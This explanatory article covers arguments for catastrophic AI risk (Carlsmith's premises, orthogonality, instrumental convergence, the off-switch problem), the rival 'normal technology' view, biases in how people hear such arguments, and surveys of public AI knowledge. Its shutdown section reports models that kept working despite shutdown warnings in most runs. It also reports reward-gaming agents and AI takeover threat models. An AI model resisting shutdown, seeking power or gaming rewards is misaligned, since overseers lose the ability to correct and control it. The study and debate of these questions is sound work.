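# Public understanding of AI risk arguments and the background knowledge they assume

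## The argument for catastrophic AI risk and what a listener must already know

The argument for catastrophic AI risk is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, mainly by pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. Supporters call this an existential risk, which means either human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom published early versions of the argument in 2008 and 2012, and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later wrote books about it. In 2023, leading AI researchers signed public statements asking for more attention to the danger. The European Union has since included loss of control among the four systemic risks that companies developing general-purpose AI must assess under its code of practice, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing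 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

How well people understand the argument for catastrophic AI risk is a separate question from whether it is right. People who make the argument assume that listeners already know what AI systems can do, what specialists mean by words like "agent" and "aligned", and some ideas about why an AI system's goals are hard to set. A listener without this background may reject a claim the argument doesn't make, or accept one for the wrong reason.

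### The steps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has collected ten arguments for existential risk. The first on its list, "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the standard version. In paraphrase:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that fit human welfare and human values.
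3. Developers will build or select the systems for high competence, and competence will bring them the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future and steer it against long-run human interests.

Of the other nine arguments, one compares AI to a new species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Another describes people handing over more and more decisions to AI, without any AI being hostile. AI Impacts also lists replies to the four steps: AI goals may not tend to be bad for humans, greater competence may not outweigh every other kind of power, and the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which few people regard as an existential risk.

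In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument into six premises about the world up to 2070, which gives readers more claims to disagree with. He assigns each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Carlsmith's premise, shortened | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and grasp what gaining power would do for those plans | 65% |
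| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

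The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

The two versions differ most over goals. In the AI Impacts version, people fail to find out how to set an AI system's goals. Carlsmith's third premise is that building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but that people would still want to use. Carlsmith also stresses that a system that seeks power will not automatically get it, since it would still need things like money, computers, secrecy, and human workers or automated factories.

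Each of the four short steps brings its own background, of three kinds.

| Step | Facts about capability and its pace | Special meanings of words | Alignment ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build AI agents | Chatbots can already act as agents and carry out tasks on a computer | Agent, goal | None |
| 2. The goals are wrong | Developers shape behaviour by training and do not write it out as rules | Aligned, misaligned | Orthogonality |
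| 3. The systems gain power | AI may come to outperform people at research, strategy, hacking and persuasion, perhaps quickly | Intelligence, power | Instrumental convergence |
| 4. People lose control | By then AI may run much of the economy and its machinery | Loss of control | Why switching off may fail |

### Words that mean something else

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Carlsmith's everyday example is a person who wants to travel to New York and so buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A thermostat does not qualify, because it makes no plans. The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or malice. A "goal" is whatever the system plans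 to bring about, and for Carlsmith the system need only come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, deducing and communicating. It doesn't include wisdom or decency, so a gifted fraudster counts as intelligent. "Power" means anything that helps an agent pursue a wide variety of objectives, and examples range from electricity to political influence. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

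Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Many failures aren't alignment failures. In Carlsmith's office comparison, an employee who gives a bad presentation has merely failed, while one who steals from the company is misaligned. Misalignment can also be minor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned under the usual definitions, so a listener who agrees that AI systems will be "misaligned" may be conceding very little.

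"Loss of control" has a similar range of meanings. Uuk and colleagues use it for the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is much less severe than humanity permanently losing control of its future.

### How a chatbot is made, and how it becomes an agent

Many people know one fact about chatbots, that they predict the next word. This describes the first stage of their training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the whole training process.

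A chatbot begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through it. For text, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a good network puts most of its probability on "Paris". When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Grammar, facts and styles of reasoning all help with prediction, so the network learns them without anyone programming them in.

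The resulting network can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers first show it good answers to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The score sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

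Then developers build software around the model, known as scaffolding, which lets it plan and use tools. The model writes a command, for instance to search a database. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is finished. The model still predicts text at each step, but the system as a whole can now take actions. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) gives an example from genetics in which a language model connected to genomics databases scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

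The AI risk argument depends mainly on what happens after pre-training. Post-training could give a model something like a goal, and that goal could be the wrong one, because developers can only reward what they manage to measure. Thorstad describes a simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, that learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. Both systems were very simple. Scaffolding makes step 1 of the argument true. Someone who knows only about pre-training will find talk of an AI "wanting" anything absurd, which is a sensible reaction given what they know.

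This picture is also increasingly dated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from larger models alone. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the behavior it produces is not a separate layer on top of a neutral model. Lin also warns against the opposite mistake of treating fluent, competent output as good evidence of beliefs or desires, and would reserve such words for carefully specified functions.

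### Three ideas about goals

**Orthogonality** is the claim that a system can be highly capable whatever its goals are. Carlsmith observes that a program built for a form of chess in which the aim is to lose would not start to see the point of winning as it became more intelligent. The claim contradicts a natural reaction to Bostrom's well-known example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible, which is that anything that clever would surely see that this is stupid.

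*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends the natural view that intelligence always comes with values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This seems a better objection to orthogonality as a prediction than as a claim about what is possible. Carlsmith concedes that intelligence and goals might be closely linked in practice even if any pairing could exist in principle. The risk argument can also rest on the weaker reading in Tarsney, that making a system very capable does not *guarantee* that it will have any particular goals.

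People disagree about how reassuring the behaviour of existing models is. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer instructed only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sound moral reasons. Thorstad infers that systems trained on most of human writing will not take instructions as literally as the machines in older thought experiments. That is a fair inference about understanding, but a system can understand what people want and still act against it, as a con artist does. A model's account of what it would do is also weaker evidence than what it does. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators favour tests of deceptive behaviour over self-report.

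**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. For example, people who want to travel, open a bakery or fund a church all have a use for savings. Something similar has appeared in simple systems. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek, the players learned to seize blocks and ramps, although the reward was only for hiding or finding.

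Thorstad accepts that money helps with almost anything, but he would still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that are often treated as one. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many agents will therefore pursue it, and the third is that many agents will pursue it so far that success would disempower humanity. Only the third supports the AI risk argument, and it needs far more support than the first. Tarsney uses a formal model of choice and finds at least an element of truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But the idea has limited predictive value, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. It predicts best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which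 are unfortunately the agents that matter for the AI risk argument.

**The off-switch problem** is a difficulty with the common-sense reply that people could turn off a misbehaving system. A builder who badly wants to finish a job, and knows the client may call to cancel it, has a reason to leave the phone off. Similarly, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a version of this claim. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably act to prevent people from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it.

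*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the existential version needs more than this. An agent may have several goals, and one could be to respect human wishes. A world-ending catastrophe would also frustrate most goals, so an agent might welcome being stopped before causing one. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care, apart from the consequences, whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the foul thing in its mouth but still drops it when told.

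The experiments are suggestive but narrow. Thorstad examines one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, and the resistance disappeared. So a model can carry on despite a shutdown warning just to finish its task, but clear instructions usually stop it. Neither experiment tested a situation in which carrying on would do serious harm.

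Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight AI properties, including self-preservation, that could contribute to loss of control. They rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the studies' quality, not a probability. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

### What happens when a listener multiplies the steps

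Suppose a listener gives each of Carlsmith's six premises an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before. The chance that all six are true is then 26%, so the listener can consistently find each premise likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. This may surprise a speaker who has heard "yes, probably" six times. At 90% per premise, the chance would be 53%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the argument's best-known advocates, thinks this way of reasoning tends to produce probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages on Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the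 rest, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for the error. People do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the early stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look improbable.

The charge does not apply to every such calculation. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound because catastrophe could come without all six premises holding. But he adds that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much must be true for it to hold. In *Comments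 on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares calls the figure "much too low".

The number of steps is partly a choice of presentation. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by Herman Cappelen and colleagues, quotes a version with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. At 80% each, that gives 64%, though this version covers the next few thousand years, a much longer window than Carlsmith's. Splitting survival into many steps can also raise the estimate of risk. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in each of the next hundred years. That looks like a cautious guess, but it comes to a 63% chance that everyone dies. A listener who gets 26% from six steps would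 do well to ask whether they would give the same figure if asked about the conclusion directly.

### AI as a normal technology

The main rival view starts from the history of technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published it as an essay in April 2025 and restated it that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a long chain of causes connects a more capable AI system to any effect on society, and that benefits and harms arrive when people use the system. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages: new methods such as language models, products such as an AI code editor, early adoption, and wider adaptation. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone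 can see the drawbacks of the delay.

Two conclusions follow, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person could accept one without the other. The first is that economic change will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing fast. The second is that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and to Narayanan and Kapoor such control does not seem particularly hard. Many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures on a large payment does not have to rely on each clerk's honesty.

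"Normal" has a special meaning here, and readers have misunderstood it much as they misunderstand "agent". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the original essay that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", a line the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard singled out. They compare AI to electricity. Their view also doesn't depend on progress stalling. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them supporters, and they say a breakthrough should not lose them any.

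This view mostly does not dispute step 1. It makes step 2 less important, since control would not depend on getting the goals right, and it rejects the inference in step 3 from competence to power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination addresses the central disagreement more directly. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent would also work against the people containing it, and outside controls might fail if it were cleverer than the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an opponent could exist. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they count the tools that humans use, including AI, as part of human ability. Whether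 a reader fears step 3 or trusts controls like the bank's two signatures will depend largely on whether they find that answer convincing.

### Hearing of it, restating it, accepting it

"Understanding" the AI risk argument can mean having heard that some experts fear AI could end humanity, being able to restate the argument's steps so that a supporter would recognise them, or accepting its conclusion. People can know about the experts' fear without being able to restate the argument, or restate it without accepting the conclusion. They can also accept the conclusion without being able to restate the argument, for example because a film made them afraid of AI.

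People can restate an argument accurately without accepting it. Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's six premises almost word for word, then argues that the usual support for them fails. Harms paraphrased the five-stage case against near-certain doom made by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger confirmed that the paraphrase was accurate, but neither changed the other's mind. Even well-informed people can fail to restate each other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI takeover, mostly talked past them in a long response. After several readings, they still could not tell where they and he disagreed about AI's powers of prediction and persuasion.

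Having heard of the danger, being able to explain it and believing in it are different things, and a study of public opinion may measure only one of them. Belief also comes in degrees. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6% and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure of doom, but still encourages readers to take jobs in alignment.

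## Explanations of why outsiders find the argument strange

People who hear the AI risk argument for the first time often find it bizarre. Supporters tend to say that listeners lack knowledge or make a mistake, or that speakers explain the argument badly, while sceptics tend to say that it sounds strange because it is weak. Most of the research behind these explanations is about other subjects, such as climate change, epidemics and physics teaching, so applying it to AI is guesswork until someone tests it.

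### Too many steps at once

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and an argument's conclusion. Yudkowsky introduced the idea in an October 2007 blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He argues that people in small hunter-gatherer bands shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis could tell the others where it was without explaining what an oasis is. He thinks people still expect explanations to be that short. Speakers give the last step of an argument and skip the earlier ones, and listeners who hear a claim with no visible support conclude that the speaker is a crank.

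The claim that an AI system built to cure cancer might resist being switched off sounds like the plot of a film to outsiders because it combines several unfamiliar ideas in one sentence. To understand it, a listener needs to know the special meaning of "resist", roughly how developers train such systems, and the off-switch problem. Each of these ideas might seem reasonable if explained separately.

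The evolutionary story behind inferential distance is speculative, but the explanation doesn't depend on it. The explanation predicts that people who learn the argument one step at a time will find the conclusion less strange than people who hear only the conclusion. If people who could restate every step still found the conclusion absurd, inferential distance would not be the reason.

Supporters can also misuse the idea that outsiders lack background knowledge. If they treat every objection as a sign of missing background, no objection can ever count against the argument. It is also sensible for listeners to withhold belief until they have heard every step, because until then they can't distinguish supporters of the argument from sellers of miracle cures, who also claim knowledge that their audience lacks.

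### Why experts explain badly

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something that you know. *Made to Stick*, the Heath brothers' book about why some ideas catch on, describes the best-known demonstration, which Elizabeth Newton ran for her 1990 Stanford psychology doctorate. Newton asked "tappers" to pick a song from a list of 25 famous ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and knock out its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would get half the songs right, but listeners got 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers overestimated because they could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking.

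*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) describes a later experiment in which people were paid to predict how long a stranger would take to solve a puzzle. People who had seen the solution guessed 216 seconds on average, and the others guessed 281. The true average was 422 seconds, counting ten minutes for everyone who failed. The people who had seen the solution therefore guessed less accurately and earned less. Yet when 53 other participants chose whose earnings to share, 33 picked someone who had seen the solution. Only 14 people attempted the puzzles, so the 422 is rough, but the gap between the two groups' predictions doesn't depend on it.

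The curse of knowledge can set in quickly. *The "Curse of Knowledge" or Why Intuition About Teaching Often Fails* (Wieman, 2007) describes students who could not believe that anyone would hold a misconception they had expressed themselves a few months earlier.

Someone who works on alignment knows the qualifications that come with the word "agent", while a newcomer may think of spies or estate agents. If the curse of knowledge is at work, speakers will overestimate how much of the argument their audience followed, and the most experienced speakers may be the worst judges. Feedback should help, since Loewenstein and colleagues found in another experiment that the effect shrank once participants had practice and saw how others had actually done. None of this bears on whether the AI risk argument is right, because people explaining a false theory would have the same trouble.

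### Adding when the quantity doubles

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that keep doubling, usually by treating the growth as a straight line. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every year. Over five years it grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 hours, or about four working days. A listener who sees that the first year added one hour, and assumes each later year will too, expects 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 6 hours, which is less than one working day.

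Real errors can be much larger. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which people estimated the spread of a disease. Among those told that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and the median guess was 15,000 cases against a true figure of 999,253. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, 67% showed the bias, and the median guess was 256,000.

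*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that mathematical training does not reliably keep people from underestimating exponential growth. Knowing about the bias does not reliably prevent it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than four in five of the people who had to estimate case numbers thought that others would guess too low, but they guessed too low themselves.

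Correcting the error can change opinions about policy, which makes this explanation attractive to people who want to warn the public. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, conducted in March 2020. Participants in the first underestimated the virus's recent growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low only for the last two, so complacency alone doesn't explain the error. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the mistake reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing. In the third, everyone was told the doubling time, but some participants worked out the future number of cases in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go, and they also supported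 distancing more. Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to shift. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the virus was in the news every day and threatened people personally. Those conditions may not hold for many people who hear arguments about AI risk.

Forecasting by adding rather than doubling is a mistake only if the quantity keeps doubling. Epidemics eventually slow down, and a listener who expects AI progress to slow down too may give a low forecast without making an arithmetic error. The bias also affects only the parts of the argument about pace. Someone could extrapolate perfectly and still see no reason why a very capable system would have bad goals.

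### Loyalty to a group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that people often judge a danger by what their own social group thinks of it. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on climate change in the United States. If people were unconcerned because they did not understand the science, those with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers should have been the most concerned.

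In *Key Insight*, a post about the research, Kahan reports that the less concerned answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly on average and the more concerned 12.3, a trivial difference. But high scorers tended to be more worried than low scorers among people who favour equality and strong communities, and less worried among people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom. The Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the study, concluded that polarisation was greatest among the highest scorers.

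Kahan argues that one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so people who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend their side. In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), he says that more information can help, as long as no group feels that accepting evidence would be a betrayal.

Two later findings qualify this. *Understanding the human dimensions of a sustainable energy transition* reports that people who know more about climate change itself, as distinct from science in general, are generally more concerned about it. Evidence also does not usually drive people further apart. In *Contested science*, only 11.9% of participants moved further towards their own side after seeing evidence about climate change, and 8.8% did so for nanotechnology. Well-informed people can also disagree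 without either side being at fault, because they may have learned from different sources that they had reason to trust.

This explanation also applies only where groups already have a position on AI risk, since someone whose friends have never discussed it has no side to defend. These groups need not be political parties. An AI researcher whose career depends on the technology has a reason to dismiss the danger, and an AI safety researcher whose friends all fear it has a reason not to dismiss it. If identity drives these opinions, teaching people more will barely change the average opinion and will push the groups apart.

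### Perhaps the premises are weak

Sceptics have a simpler explanation: the argument may seem strange because it is a bad one. Thorstad and Narayanan, for example, know the argument's steps well and reject particular ones. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI safety research has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones that affect people unequally.

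Some listeners distrust the type of argument more than any single step in it. A laboratory scientist has usually seen many plausible chains of reasoning fail at the first experiment, and may treat any conclusion reached mainly by abstract reasoning as unproven. Such a person might write "5%" on a survey without really believing that the risk is about 5%. The scientist is applying something like a reasonable rule about evidence, which a supporter can mistake for a failure to follow the argument. Supporters reply that nobody can collect data on human extinction in advance. This is also true of every false prophecy of doom, so it isn't a reason to believe the argument about AI, but it does show that waiting for conclusive evidence is a bad policy if the danger is real.

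If the sceptics are right, people who study the argument will get better at naming the premise they reject, but they will not become more likely to accept the conclusion. The same few premises will also be rejected repeatedly. If well-informed sceptics regularly changed their minds, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### The deficit model and its critics

Inferential distance and exponential growth bias both imply that the listener doesn't understand something. The extreme form of this idea is what social scientists call the deficit model, which holds that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, and that information would end the disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often explained public mistrust of new technology this way, although social research has found the explanation flawed.

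The British sociologist Brian Wynne based the best-known criticism on the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on their hills, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of their sheep. Officials expected the problem to pass within about three weeks because their scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, it kept getting into the grass, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists also ignored what the farmers told them about how hill sheep live and graze. The farmers stopped believing official statements, and Wynne argued that their distrust, which would have counted as ignorance on a science quiz, was a reasonable judgement about the people making those statements.

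Someone who hears an AI company warn of extinction while building more powerful systems may understand the argument and still doubt the company's motives. Learning more about neural networks would not settle that doubt.

People sometimes keep a false belief about a plain matter of fact even after hearing the truth. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* gives the example of American Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to believe wrongly that their government spends more on defence than on health care. But information can change some minds. Three sentences about doubling changed people's support for social distancing, so critics of the deficit model would go too far if they said that knowledge makes no difference. Even so, there is little reason to expect information to end a disagreement.

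The deficit model also assumes that experts are sure of the facts. But Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, found that the engineers who built the systems knew how many things could go wrong. People who were committed to the missiles but did not build them were the most confident in their accuracy, while people who opposed them or preferred another technology were doubtful. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, a dip MacKenzie called the certainty trough. O'Donovan and colleagues used the idea to predict that the people closest to AI would be less certain about it than those one step away.

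It isn't clear who counts as one step away from AI. It could be an investor who is sure that all will be well or a campaigner who is sure that everyone will die. The trough also describes how certain people are, not how worried they are. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1% and 30% is very uncertain but still worried.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When people learn more | When experts are compared with the public | When informed opponents talk at length |
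|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential distance | Those who learn the missing steps find the conclusion less strange | People who know the alignment ideas find it least strange; other AI researchers may be as puzzled as anyone | They move closer together |
| Curse of knowledge | Explanations improve only if speakers find out what listeners missed | Experts overestimate how much the public has followed | Misunderstandings clear up, because each side can correct the other |
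| Exponential growth bias | Practice with doubling raises forecasts; general science lessons do not | Both groups guess too low by intuition; experts who calculate do better | They agree on the arithmetic and argue about how long the doubling will last |
| Identity-based reasoning | The average hardly changes and the groups move apart | Experts also divide along group lines | Few change their minds, especially in front of their own side |
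| Weak premises | People can say more exactly what they reject, and belief does not rise | Many experts who know every step reject the conclusion | They still disagree, and always about the same few premises |
| Deficit model | Disagreement with experts fades | Experts agree with each other and the public does not | They end up agreeing |
| Certainty trough | Those who start building the technology become less sure | Builders are less sure than committed people one step away | The person closer to the work hedges more |

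Evidence that people who know more about AI risk also worry more would be consistent with inferential distance but would only weakly support it. People who already find the argument convincing are more likely to read about it and to take jobs in AI safety, so their belief may have come before their knowledge. A better test would be to teach the argument's steps to people chosen at random and compare their level of worry with that of people who had not learned the steps. Comparisons between AI researchers and the public have a similar problem, because the two groups also differ in income, education and what they stand to gain from AI.

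Long conversations between informed opponents are the best way to tell the explanations apart, but people tend to expect too much of these conversations. In 1995 the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward wrote that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will quickly narrow the disagreement. According to an interview with Ross for the podcast You Are Not So Smart, that confidence usually doesn't last long. If informed opponents still disagree after a long conversation, that counts against the deficit model, but the disagreement could come from either group loyalty or weak premises. To find out which, a researcher could check whether the participants' final positions match their politics and employers, or whether people from the same party and laboratory still disagree about the same premise.

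## Tests of what the public knows about AI

Most surveys about AI measure people's opinions or how much they think they know. A knowledge test has right and wrong answers, so it is a better measure of whether people have the background that the AI risk argument assumes. The tests so far cover how chatbots work, a few technical terms, and what AI systems can already do. Researchers seem not to have tested a national sample on alignment ideas such as instrumental convergence, so nobody knows how many people could restate the harder steps of the argument.

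### How people think a chatbot produces its answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Their write-up dealt mainly with attitudes, but they released the full dataset, and Punya Mishra analysed the knowledge questions in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
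| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a prewritten script: 21%; passing on what a human writes: 6% |
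| What is a "hallucination"? | AI making things up: 51% | AI creating images in its mind: 21%; AI getting overwhelmed by too many questions: 18% |

On the third question, 28% of people chose the right answer, barely more than the 25% expected if everyone had picked at random from the four options. Some of them probably guessed, so even fewer knew the answer. The wrong answers weren't random, since 45% of people chose the database and only 6% thought that a human writes the replies. Many people seem to have a definite idea of how a chatbot works, and the most common idea resembles a search engine.

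Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. The question about learning matters more for the AI risk argument. The second step of the standard version, that people will fail to give AI systems the right goals, depends on the fact that developers shape behaviour by training. A third of Americans think that programmers write the rules. Their obvious reply is that programmers should write a rule against harming people, which makes sense given what they believe about AI. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script will assume that if it threatens a user, somebody wrote the threat.

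Using chatbots does not seem to teach people much about how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% knew how a chatbot produces an answer and 44% wrongly chose the database, almost the same percentages as among everyone else. Frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about learning, though. People who had never used a chatbot were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% to 49%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

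Dutch people make a similar mistake. The IT company Conclusion tested 1,000 people on twenty statements about AI for *The Netherlands fails the AI language test* (2026). The average score was 5.1 out of 10, just below the usual Dutch pass mark of 5.5. Forty-seven per cent thought that generative AI searches for existing information and summarises it, and only 14% knew that it creates new content. While 81% recognised the word "deepfake", 42% knew what a hallucination is. We can't use these percentages to rank the Dutch against the Americans, because the two tests worded their questions differently. They do show that the mistaken belief that generative AI works like a search engine is common outside the United States and was still common in 2026.

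The lack of knowledge also predates ChatGPT. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed about a thousand Germans in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another thousand in July 2023. They found that people did not know how text-generating programs work, where the data comes from, or who is responsible for the text.

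People may think of a chatbot as a search engine partly because they use it as one. Conclusion found that 69% of Dutch people use AI as a search assistant, by far the most common use. Another reason may be that few people hear a better explanation. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 about language models and health. They seldom found an explanation that the models generate new text, even in discussions of the risks, which were mostly about wrong or poor information. Coverage of other subjects may be better, but readers have a strong reason to want to know where an answer about health came from.

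### Why "it predicts the next word" is only partly right

The right answer to Searchlight's third question is a common misconception if people take it as a complete description of language models. Lin lists "just autocomplete" first among six mistaken beliefs about them. The phrase leaves out post-training and the tools that developers add, such as web search.

Web search makes the "wrong" answer partly right. A user who sees a chatbot search the web would be fairly accurate in saying that it looked something up, but mistaken in thinking that it found an *exact answer*, because the model still writes a new reply based on the pages it finds and can misreport them.

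A respondent can also get the question right and still misunderstand AI in a way that matters for the AI risk argument. For example, a man who thinks that chatbots are just autocomplete and could never carry out a plan would pick next-word prediction and score a point. His neighbour, who thinks that chatbots search a database and then act on what they find, for instance by booking a flight, would score nothing, although she has a better idea of what an AI agent does. Researchers who want to know who can follow the AI risk argument would do better to ask whether developers write out the rules that a model follows, or whether a chatbot can take actions on a computer.

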